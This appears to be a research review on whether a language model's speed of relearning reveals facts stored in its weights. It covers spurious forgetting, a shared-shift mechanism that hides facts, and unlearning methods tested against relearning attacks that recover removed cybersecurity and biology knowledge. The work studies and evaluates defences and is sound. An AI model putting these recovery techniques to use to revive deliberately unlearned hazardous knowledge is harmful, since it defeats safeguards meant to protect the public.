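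A model that never saw the fact in training should show how much inference contributes, since it can make the same guesses if it has the same background knowledge. This condition is hard to meet because filtering a whole subject out of the training data also removes the related facts that make guessing possible. The filtered model then learns the fact slowly, and anyone comparing the two models would mistake the other model's inferences for memories. The ideal baseline would lack only the fact being tested, which would mean pretraining a separate model for each fact or small group of independent facts.

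Facts that break the usual pattern are an easier control. If a man with a Norwegian name grew up speaking Spanish, a model that infers his language from his name will start with the wrong answer, which should slow its learning. Learning such a fact fast is therefore better evidence of storage than learning a typical one fast. But exceptions are rare and perhaps unusually memorable, so testing them reveals little about how many ordinary facts a model has stored.

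### 1948 or 1949?

A more general control applies the idea of the shuffled birthdays to a real fact, comparing the true answer with an equally plausible false one. Researchers can train one copy of a model on the statement that the World Health Organization began in 1948 and another on the same statement with 1949, keeping the learning rate and batches the same. They then count how many steps each copy needs before it gives the year it is being taught a higher probability than the other year. General knowledge about the organization, its name and the period supports both years about equally. If the weights store the true date, the copy trained on 1948 should need fewer steps.

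Part of the difference in learning speed may only reflect the starting probabilities. Suppose that before training the model gives 1948 a probability of 0.04 and 1949 a probability of 0.035, and that each training step doubles the odds of the year being learned. The odds start at 1 to 24 and about 1 to 28, so either year would take five steps to become more likely than all the alternatives combined. If the copy learning 1948 takes two steps and the copy learning 1949 takes five, the starting probabilities don't explain the gap.

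Comparing 1948 with 1949 for this organization alone is not enough, because 1948 may be easier for the model to produce for reasons unrelated to the organization. The test should also include institutions that began in 1949, with the model fine-tuned on each year for every institution. Let σ be the number of steps saved when the model already stores the fact, and δ the number that 1948 saves over 1949 for any institution. The false year then takes σ + δ steps longer than the true one for institutions that began in 1948, and σ − δ steps longer for those that began in 1949. The average of these two gaps is σ. If the gaps are four steps and two, storage saves three steps and 1948 saves one.

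A gap in learning speed could arise because the stored year makes the true answer faster to learn or because it makes the false one slower to learn. Which of these happens doesn't matter for detecting storage, since both require the weights to favour the right year. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have stored the date too weakly to affect the speed.

*Believe It or Not* comes close to this control by relating a false answer's starting probability to how well training implants it. But all 24 of its implanted facts were false, so it cannot compare how quickly a model learns a true date with how quickly it learns a false one. Gekhman et al. and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi timed only true answers. Their experiments would be fairly easy to repeat with a matched false answer for every fact, and the result would better distinguish memory from guesswork than another measurement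 of how fast models learn true answers.

Even this comparison does not rule out strict deduction. A model might have read that the organization celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1998 without ever reading when it was founded. The anniversary would favour 1948 over 1949 as strongly as a stored founding date would.

### Does a model know what follows from its facts?

If the training texts give the year of an organization's fiftieth anniversary but not its founding year, the founding year is a borderline case for the definition of a stored fact. Had the organization begun in 1949, the texts would have put the anniversary in 1999, and the weights would be different. In that sense the weights do hold the founding year, indirectly. This is not true of an example from Mehri and Schütze, in which the training text says that a woman named Mary grew up in France, attended French schools and writes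 in French, but never mentions her native language. A model should infer that it is French. But if Mary's first language had been Breton and the text had been the same, the weights would also have been the same. The model can therefore give the right answer without having stored it.

So it seems reasonable to count a fact as stored when it follows strictly from other stored facts, but not when they only make it likely. Taken literally, this standard would mean that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them. A model may also store two premises but be unable to combine them, as BERT was with the leopards and snails. The deduction helps predict what a model will answer only if the model can make it.

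A developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge has reason to use a broader standard. If a user can get the remaining pieces from the model and put them together, it matters little that the model never stored the conclusion. Wu, Yadav and colleagues therefore require unlearning to remove what implies a fact, and Wei and colleagues also count evidence that only makes the fact probable. By either standard, a model that relearns a fact quickly because it can deduce that fact has failed to unlearn it. But someone asking whether an ordinary model's training data contained the fact should not conclude from such fast learning that it did, since the data may have contained only the premises.

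## Why would a stored fact fall silent and return quickly?

Researchers try to explain why stored facts come back quickly by training networks from scratch on invented biographies with random details, so that they know exactly which facts they have taught.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used this approach to study what happens to old facts when a model learns new ones. Each invented person had a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, all independent of one another, and a place of work determined by the employer. The researchers pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, then trained it on questions about those people until its accuracy was nearly 100%. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in the biographies. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions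 fell to about 10%.

The old facts were still in the weights. The researchers took copies of the model from different stages of the new training, retrained each copy for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly 100% of the tested questions right, and the copy from the end of the new training got 96%. The retraining data didn't contain these answers, as with held-out facts after unlearning. Guessing can't explain the result, since there were 100 possible majors, 300 universities and 67,200 birthdays.

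The paper measures the fall to 10% by the average probability of the right answer's first token, and the recovery by the share of answers that were entirely right. However, its comparison of training methods, which apparently scores full answers, also gives an accuracy of only 11% after the new training.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, because performance falls while the knowledge remains. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it has stored to the task. As evidence, they report that the first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training had, as if undoing it. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%. But the old and new questions had the same format, so it is unclear what ability the model could have lost by practising on the new ones.

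### A shift that hides many facts at once

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a more specific mechanism in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they drew group A's answers from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. Then they trained the network on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, without repeating any of the old biographies.

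Recall of group A's facts first collapsed to 12%, well before the network had learned most of the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never reappeared in training, and finally went into a slow, lasting decline. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start, with no collapse.

To find the cause, the researchers built a much simpler network that links keys to values. A key stands for a person and the attribute in question, and its value is the answer. Each key is

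k = √α μ + √(1−α) e

where μ is a vector of length one that all keys share, e is a random vector of length one for that fact alone, and α sets the size of the shared part. In real text, the shared part could come from the wording, since every sentence about a hometown looks much like the others. With many dimensions, the random parts are almost at right angles to each other, so the dot product of any two keys is close to α.

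The network multiplies a key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, h, and computes a score for each answer from it. A training step on a new fact also moves the hidden state of an old fact, in proportion to the dot product of their keys. When all the new facts are taken together, each old hidden state moves by about

Δh ≈ −ηα δ̄

where η is the learning rate and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old states move together. The errors agree at first because the network spreads its guesses for the new people over both halves of the answers, while the right answers are all in B's half. The common shift therefore raises the scores of B's half for everybody.

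Suppose Ana comes from Lima and Ben from Cairo. Both answers are in A's half, and Oslo is in B's half. For Ana, the network gives Lima a score of 5, Cairo 2 and Oslo 1. For Ben, it gives Lima 2, Cairo 5 and Oslo 1. After the softmax, each right answer has a probability of 94%. Now let training on new people add 6 to Oslo's score for everyone. The network answers "Oslo" for both Ana and Ben, and the probability of each right answer drops to 12%. But Lima is still about 20 times as likely as Cairo for Ana, and the reverse is true for Ben. Subtracting 6 from Oslo's score brings back both facts, without giving the network any information about where either person comes from.

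If training had instead eroded the fact by lowering Ana's score for Lima from 5 to 1, Cairo would now score higher than Lima. Correcting Oslo's score would still leave the network giving the wrong city, so it would have to relearn Ana's hometown.

The facts in the transformer were mostly hidden in the first way. When recall had collapsed to its lowest point, 12%, the right answer still ranked first within A's half for 86% of the old facts. After 500 steps, this share had fallen only to 83%.

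### Why the shift reverses

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length before the network computes its scores. Suppose a hidden state has a shared part of length s and, at right angles to it, an individual part of length σ that identifies the person. Rescaling the hidden state to length one gives the individual part a length of σ/√(s² + σ²). If σ is 1, increasing s from 0 to 2 shrinks this length from 1 to 0.45.

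Early in the new training, this shrinking helps, because the individual parts of the new people's states point confidently to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, the individual parts point to the right answers and the shared part gets in their way, so training starts to reduce it. Palit and colleagues derive the rate at which the shift changes:

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

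Here d is the number of dimensions. γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the individual parts. After the first few steps, γ_sh is close to zero because the predictions are already in the correct half. The shift then grows while γ_ind is negative and shrinks once γ_ind turns positive. The old keys contain the same μ as the new ones, so undoing the shift for the new people also undoes it for group A.

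In the simple network, removing normalization made the collapse permanent. Even with normalization, recovery was incomplete, partly because the force that reduces the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear. The output layer also kept some of its skew toward B's half, and freezing that layer raised recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

Timing in the transformer also fits this account. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the network had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. Progress on the new facts mattered more than the number of steps. With 125 new people instead of 500, however, the percentage was 89%.

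### Undoing the shift in trained models

The researchers tested the explanation by removing the shift from the trained transformer. For each attribute, they averaged the change in every answer's score over group A and subtracted that average from each person's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. In a version of the transformer with feed-forward layers, the subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. An average over 2,000 people doesn't contain each person's birthplace, so the weights must have kept those answers.

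They then tracked 422 facts from the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. In separate runs, they trained it on two kinds of new facts: invented people with random employers, cities and languages, and real products whose manufacturers it hadn't learned. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

Questions about the old facts had varied wording, so the researchers couldn't average their hidden states as before. They edited the weights instead. For each weight matrix in the model's layers, they took the total change since the start of the new training and removed its largest single component:

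W_edited = W − λ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The vectors u₁ and v₁ give the direction in which the matrix changed most, and λ₁ gives the size of that change. This component made up only about 15% of a typical update's squared size. The control was to remove a random component of the same size instead. The table shows percentage recall of the old facts, which was 87% before the new training.

| New facts | Step | As trained | Largest component removed | Random component removed |
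|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

The edit also reduced recall of the new facts at step 400, from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. It might therefore have just returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, the researchers compared the edited and unedited models at points where they recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

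Without the edit, recall of the old facts partly recovered during training on invented people but kept falling during training on products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product helps predict its maker, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. If so, a fact can remain hidden for as long as training continues. But they studied only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways.

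The mechanism doesn't fully explain the earlier biography experiment. Zheng and colleagues drew the new people's details from the same lists as the old people's, and under that condition Palit and colleagues saw slow forgetting and no collapse. In the biography experiment, some other change that affected all the old facts must have hidden them, perhaps a change in how the model answers questions.

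### Facts that training overwrites

Erosion comes from the individual parts of the keys. Two random parts are never exactly at right angles, so each new fact also moves each old one slightly, and differently for each fact. The training does not reverse these small changes, which also push the network towards particular wrong answers. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

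When the researchers blocked the shared change at every training step, the simple network's accuracy on old facts no longer collapsed, but it still declined gradually. After 5,000 steps it was 45%, compared with 51% without the block.

*How do language models learn facts?* reports similar experiments but describes much of the old knowledge as erased. A model that had learned facts about 64,000 invented people lost much of its accuracy on them within a few hundred steps of training on new people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns, which determine what words it uses, hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network without attention showed the same losses. The paper therefore concludes that the new facts quickly corrupt the associations in the feed-forward layers.

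The experiments don't show that this much was erased, because they didn't retrain the model on some of the people from its earlier training and test it on the others. Stable attention patterns are also compatible with hidden facts. Palit and colleagues studied a transformer with feed-forward layers, and found that those layers carried 46% of the common shift, the attention weights that pass on content carried 47%, and the weights that decide where attention goes carried only 3%. *How do language models learn facts?* also reports that accuracy on the earlier people sometimes rose again without any repetition of their biographies, which would be surprising if the facts were gone.

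Knowledge is more clearly lost when a model has no spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. They added a penalty for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself, which should discourage changes that only hide old knowledge. The model still couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, whereas a model trained on far less text could. The experiment measured how well the models predict text, not which facts they recall, but its results are hard to explain as only a loss of access.

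Lack of room is a less likely explanation for forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, because the damage Kaplan and colleagues measured came mainly from new names that resembled real ones. In the simple network's terms, the keys for realistic names would overlap more with the old keys.

### What the speed test should show

The same arithmetic may explain why hidden facts return quickly. When a researcher retrains a model on n hidden facts, the model's error on each one includes scoring the same wrong group of answers too high. The correction for this shared error reaches every old fact, including those not in the retraining data, with a weight of about α. The correction specific to one fact reaches that fact's hidden state with a weight of only 1/n. If α is 0.5 and n is 100, the weights are 0.5 and 0.01. The shared correction should therefore come first and restore many facts together, while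 eroded facts should have to be learned one by one.

Palit and colleagues tested part of this prediction in the simple network by repeating a few of its 128 old facts during the new training. When they repeated 16, the lowest accuracy on the other facts rose from 17% to 50%, but the final accuracy, which depends more on erosion, rose only from 54% to 62%. The improvement on unrepeated facts resembles the recovery in Hinton and Plaut's network from the 1980s. Repeating one fact had almost no effect, because the network soon got it right through that fact's own key and stopped correcting the shared part. Retraining should therefore include a fair number of facts, even if the researcher is interested in only one.

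The two kinds of forgetting should produce different learning curves. Suppose a researcher retrains a model on 100 old facts, holds out 100 others, and tests it on both groups. After 20 steps, the model gets 80 of each group right. After 200 steps, it gets all 100 trained facts right but still only 80 of the held-out ones. The early rise in both groups would come from a shared shift that brings facts back, and the later rise in the trained group alone would come from learning facts individually. The level where the held-out curve flattens estimates the share of facts that were hidden but intact.

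The 96% recovery in the biography experiment could be such a level, but it is weak evidence about speed because Zheng and colleagues report accuracy after a full epoch on half the old questions. That is at least 150,000 questions, or more than 3,000 steps if they kept the batch size from earlier training. Their result shows that the untouched facts had survived, but it doesn't show that a handful of steps would have been enough to bring them back.

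### Facts the model never stated

In all these experiments, the model could state the old facts before further training hid them. An ordinary model may never have been able to state its dormant knowledge, and there is little evidence that a shared shift hides that knowledge.

The closest evidence comes from the start of the OLMo experiment. The researchers had chosen the 422 old facts because the model answers them correctly, yet it missed 54 of them when they scored only its most likely next token. For 47 of these, the right answer already ranked first among the possible answers, but a continuation that wasn't an answer ranked higher. Within 25 to 30 steps of training on the new facts, recall of the old ones rose from 87% to about 93%. Every fact that the model newly got right was one of those 47. The training text always gave the answer straight after the relation, so it apparently taught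 the model to prefer answers over other continuations. A shared change thus brought out facts within a few steps without supplying them, though the model could probably have stated them already in response to a different prompt.

Much dormant knowledge doesn't fit this pattern. The solved examples in Gekhman and colleagues' prompts should already have steered the model towards the right kind of answer, yet it still missed the WeaklyKnown facts, and fine-tuning on other facts recovered few of them. Perhaps because pretraining never stored them strongly enough, many of these facts probably rank below a competing answer of the same type, as Lima ranked below Cairo in the example of erosion, so a shared correction wouldn't recover them.

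Researchers could estimate how many dormant facts a shared shift hides by ranking answers of the same type, such as cities or years, before any retraining. If the right answer usually ranks first, one correction common to all the facts could be enough. If another city or year usually ranks higher, most of the facts will need individual training, even though the weights may hold some trace of them.

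## Does slow learning show that a fact is absent?

A dormant fact that ranks below a competing answer may come back slowly even though the weights hold some trace of it. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, a fact had a 0.3 probability of being stored, and models quickly learned 90% of stored facts and 10% of unstored ones. Slow learning would lower that probability to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 0.05. If stored facts were harder to bring out, so that models quickly learned only 30% of them, fast learning would still triple the odds that a fact was stored, but slow learning would lower the probability only to 0.25.

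Stored facts can become harder to bring out for several reasons. Developers can make training less effective, as RepNoise did, or a researcher can choose a bad learning rate. Each fact can also be hidden in its own way, so that retraining on some facts does little to recover the rest. Deeb and Roger said their test on hidden birthdays might miss facts hidden this way.

### Slower than a model that never knew

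A model that has lost a fact completely should learn it about as fast as one that never had it. An unlearned model sometimes relearns more slowly than a never-trained baseline, in which case the unlearning must have done something besides removing the fact, such as damaging weights that the model needs for learning or making them harder to change with this particular training. In the two-weight network with output ab, suppose a fresh network starts with a = 0.1 and b = 0. If unlearning has left another network with a = 0.01 and b = 0, its first training step moves the output only a hundredth as far. This kind of slowdown doesn't show whether a larger network still stores the fact in other weights.

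*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) draws the same distinction for unlearning in general. Comparing an unlearned model with the original measures how much it has changed. To test whether it now resembles a model that never saw the data, researchers have to compare it with models retrained without that data. Because training is partly random, retrained models vary, so the proper baseline is a range of relearning times. An unlearned model can relearn faster or slower than that range.

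Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, found both outcomes with the same unlearning methods. They made one image generator unlearn the handwritten digit 1 and another unlearn faces labelled male in a set of celebrity portraits. Their own method trains on the images to keep, and adds a penalty when the kept and unwanted images pull the weights along the same line. They then retrained each generator on 20 of the unwanted images for 50 steps, and did the same with a baseline that had only ever seen the images to keep. The score is

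R = |p₅₀ − p₀| / |q₅₀ − q₀|

where p is the share of the unlearned generator's images that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class, q is the same share for the baseline, and the subscripts count retraining steps. A score of 1 means that both changed equally.

Unlearned generators scored between 0 and 0.32 on digits and between 1.33 and 1.53 on portraits. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the generators had really forgotten the digit but still encoded the male faces. The conclusion about faces is reasonable, although each score comes from a single run and 128 generated images. The conclusion about the digit doesn't follow, because a generator that had merely forgotten it should score about 1.

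The generator that scored zero had unlearned by gradient ascent, which ruined its image quality. Its FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was 612, compared with 20.7 for the original. The generator that unlearned by Mandal and Gottwald's method had an FID of 21.8 but still scored only 0.27, so poor image quality can't explain its low score. Perhaps the unlearning had pushed it away from drawing 1s, mostly towards 8s, and 50 steps were too few to reverse that.

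A baseline also guards against mistaking new learning for surviving knowledge. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that its relearning procedure raised the accuracy of image classifiers on a class they had never trained on from zero to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class, with an average of 33% over ten classes. Classifiers that had unlearned the class through fine-tuning averaged 32% after relearning, about the same as the baseline. Those that had unlearned it with a negative-gradient method averaged 23%, which is below the baseline and again suggests some resistance to relearning.

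### Slow relearning as a goal

Some researchers design unlearning methods to make relearning slow. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up a model's excess error over the whole of relearning:

RCD = Σₜ [E(t) − E*]

E(t) is the model's error on the forgotten data after t rounds of retraining, and E* is the error it finally reaches. If the excess errors, E(t) − E*, are 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the delay is their sum, 1.3.

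For gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, they derive an upper limit:

RCD ≤ (λ₁ / λ_d) · (L₀ − L*)

L₀ is the loss at the start of relearning, L* is the lowest possible loss, and λ₁/λ_d is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its flattest. A high ratio slows the descent because steps small enough for the steep direction make little progress along the flat one. In the worst case the derivation allows, removing 90% of the excess loss takes about 22 steps at a ratio of 10 and about 230 at a ratio of 100. Unlearning can therefore raise the limit without removing the information from the weights, either by making the model's answers worse or by making the loss harder to descend.

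Their method does, however, include something that could remove it. Besides gradient ascent on the forgotten data, they mix a little random noise into the weights at every step:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α) · noise

Multiplying the old weights by α = 0.9999 at each step would, on its own, shrink their contribution to 37% after 10,000 steps. Meanwhile, training on the retained data rebuilds what the model needs for that data.

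In one comparison of image classifiers, the baseline, which was never trained on the forgotten images, had the longest relearning delay, at 44.9. The delay was 30.8 for a classifier that had unlearned the images through random labels and 4.3 for one that had continued training on the retained images. Tran and Woo's method also produced long delays while keeping accuracy close to the baseline's. These results are consistent with partial removal. But the retraining used the forgotten images themselves, so the delay measures how fast a classifier relearns those images, not whether it recovers forgotten images left out of the retraining. Maximizing the delay is also a questionable goal, because a model that has forgotten the images should match the baseline's delay, not exceed it.

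The same experiments show how a learning rate can produce a false negative. When the classifiers had unlearned whole classes, the delays of the different methods were almost indistinguishable at a learning rate of 0.000001. Someone who tried only that rate could conclude that a classifier that still had plenty of knowledge relearned no faster than the baseline.

The advantage also disappeared in a test on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where Tran and Woo retrained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adding gradient ascent and noise to two existing unlearning methods shortened the delay from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507. Tran and Woo attribute this to Adam. Their explanation is plausible because separate step sizes can partly make up for uneven curvature, but the model and the task had also changed. The evidence is therefore stronger for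 resistance to plain gradient descent than for removal.

### Hiding facts in the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measure relearning on held-out facts. They use principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, along which a model's internal activity varies. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Their method removes the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so unlearning changes the minor ones more.

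They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining on four-fifths of the forgotten questions and testing on the rest. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to the correct answer among four options. The first row is for the original model, and the others are for unlearned models after retraining. The basic method pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions. The filter (CIR) removes common directions from each weight update.

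| Model | Years | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| Basic method | 51.5 | 55.8 | 58.8 |
| With filter | 39.4 | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| With filter and minor components | 30.9 | 31.6 | 26.4 |

The last row is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell only slightly, from 65.1 to between 63.8 and 64.7. Most of the improvement came from the filter. Without it, targeting the minor components lowered the Years score only from 51.5 to 49.5. The test sets are also small. The biology set has 144 questions, so only about 29 were held out.

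Unlearned models that start from different scores are hard to compare, so Xiao and colleagues also picked versions with nearly equal scores before retraining. Targeting the minor components still lowered the post-retraining cybersecurity score from 38.9 to 32.6. They also tried retraining that pulls the model's internal activity back towards the original's. This raised the cybersecurity score of a model unlearned through gradient ascent to 58.6, so the method can recover hidden knowledge. The model unlearned with the filter and minor components reached only 28.7.

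Their explanation of the resistance still gives a reason to doubt that the facts are gone. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that retraining reverses along component k is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσₖ² is 0.1, retraining reverses 99% of the change in 50 steps. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 5% in 50 steps and 99% in 5,000. On this formula alone, the change is slow to reverse but not permanent.

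Xiao and colleagues add that more steps may not help, because minor components carry details specific to each example. Retraining on some facts pulls these components in inconsistent directions, which average out and do little to improve accuracy on the held-out facts. But held-out scoring can miss stored facts in this situation, because if each fact is hidden separately, we should expect a low score whether or not the facts survive.

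Comparing how quickly a model learns true answers and matched false ones, as with 1948 and 1949, could still reveal such facts, because this test doesn't rely on retraining with other facts. Until someone runs it on these models, the results show strong resistance to two kinds of retraining, but the facts may have been removed.

### Forgetting that lasts 1,000 steps

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests unlearning on answers that are much harder to guess. Its 100 questions ask for specific names, dates and places from five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every one of many rephrasings of the question, both with and without other answered questions in the prompt. The paper's method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to the questions it should forget while keeping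 its output probabilities on related questions close to the original model's.

The original 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 76% of the questions. After 200 steps of unlearning with JensUn, it answered none. Singh and colleagues then retrained it on related questions whose answers it was meant to keep, and it answered 23%. So even a score of zero on this demanding test did not mean that the facts were gone. When the model had unlearned for 400 steps, it answered only 3% after the same retraining, while a model that had unlearned through gradient difference answered 53%. A judge preferred the JensUn model's general answers to the original's about half the time, so JensUn had not broken the model.

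The 3% is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the model could already answer many of the retraining questions, and training on them may have done little to weaken a habit of refusing questions about the forgotten topics. The habit JensUn teaches does seem fairly specific to those topics, since only 4.2% of answers to the related questions were refusals or garbled refusals. Retraining on some of the forgotten questions should be a better test. When Singh and colleagues retrained on two of the five topics, the model answered 3 of the 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model could answer 76% of those 60, retraining recovered about a fifth of those answers. A few of the nine may be lucky guesses, because the model had many attempts at each question.

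They also stored the 400-step model's weights at lower precision, which has revived forgotten answers in other models, but the model still answered nothing. This is weak evidence that the facts are gone, because Xu and colleagues found that lower precision also failed to revive forgotten answers in their Yi-6B model, yet retraining later restored its accuracy. JensUn makes the facts hard to bring back and may have removed many of them, but the recovery on held-out topics suggests that it didn't remove them all.

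### What would count as a credible negative result?

None of these studies combines all the controls that would make slow relearning good evidence of absence.

| Study | Retraining tried | Held-out facts | Never-trained baseline | General ability intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and Gottwald | 50 steps, one run | No | Yes | Yes, except after gradient ascent |
| Tran and Woo | Three learning rates; Adam on another model | No | Yes, for classifiers | Mostly |
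| Xiao and colleagues | Two kinds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | Several datasets, mainly one learning rate | Yes | No | Yes |

Researchers should search over training lengths and optimizers as well as learning rates, separately for each model. A large change in the weights can't replace this search, because distance in weight space is only a rough guide to resistance to relearning. Researchers should then report whether the unlearned model's best recovery falls within the baseline's range. If it falls below that range, they should check what the unlearning damaged.

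The test must also be able to detect the knowledge when it is there. Mandal and Gottwald used a privacy test meant to determine from a generator's loss whether an image was in its training data. On the forgotten class, it did little better than chance both before and after unlearning, so it can't show that anything was removed. They conclude only that unlearning did not increase the privacy risk. A useful check is to run the same retraining on a model whose facts are known to be hidden, as Deeb and Roger did.

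The number of held-out facts also matters. After Singh and colleagues retrained a model on two questions about Salem, it answered none of the other 18. If each fact had the same independent chance of returning, the 95% upper limit on that chance would be 15%. Zero out of 60 would lower the limit to about 5%.

The low recovery of random birthdays after unlearning with gradient difference is still the closest thing to a credible negative result, because Deeb and Roger's experiment had nearly all of these controls. But they used only one kind of retraining, and the model had learned the birthdays during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.
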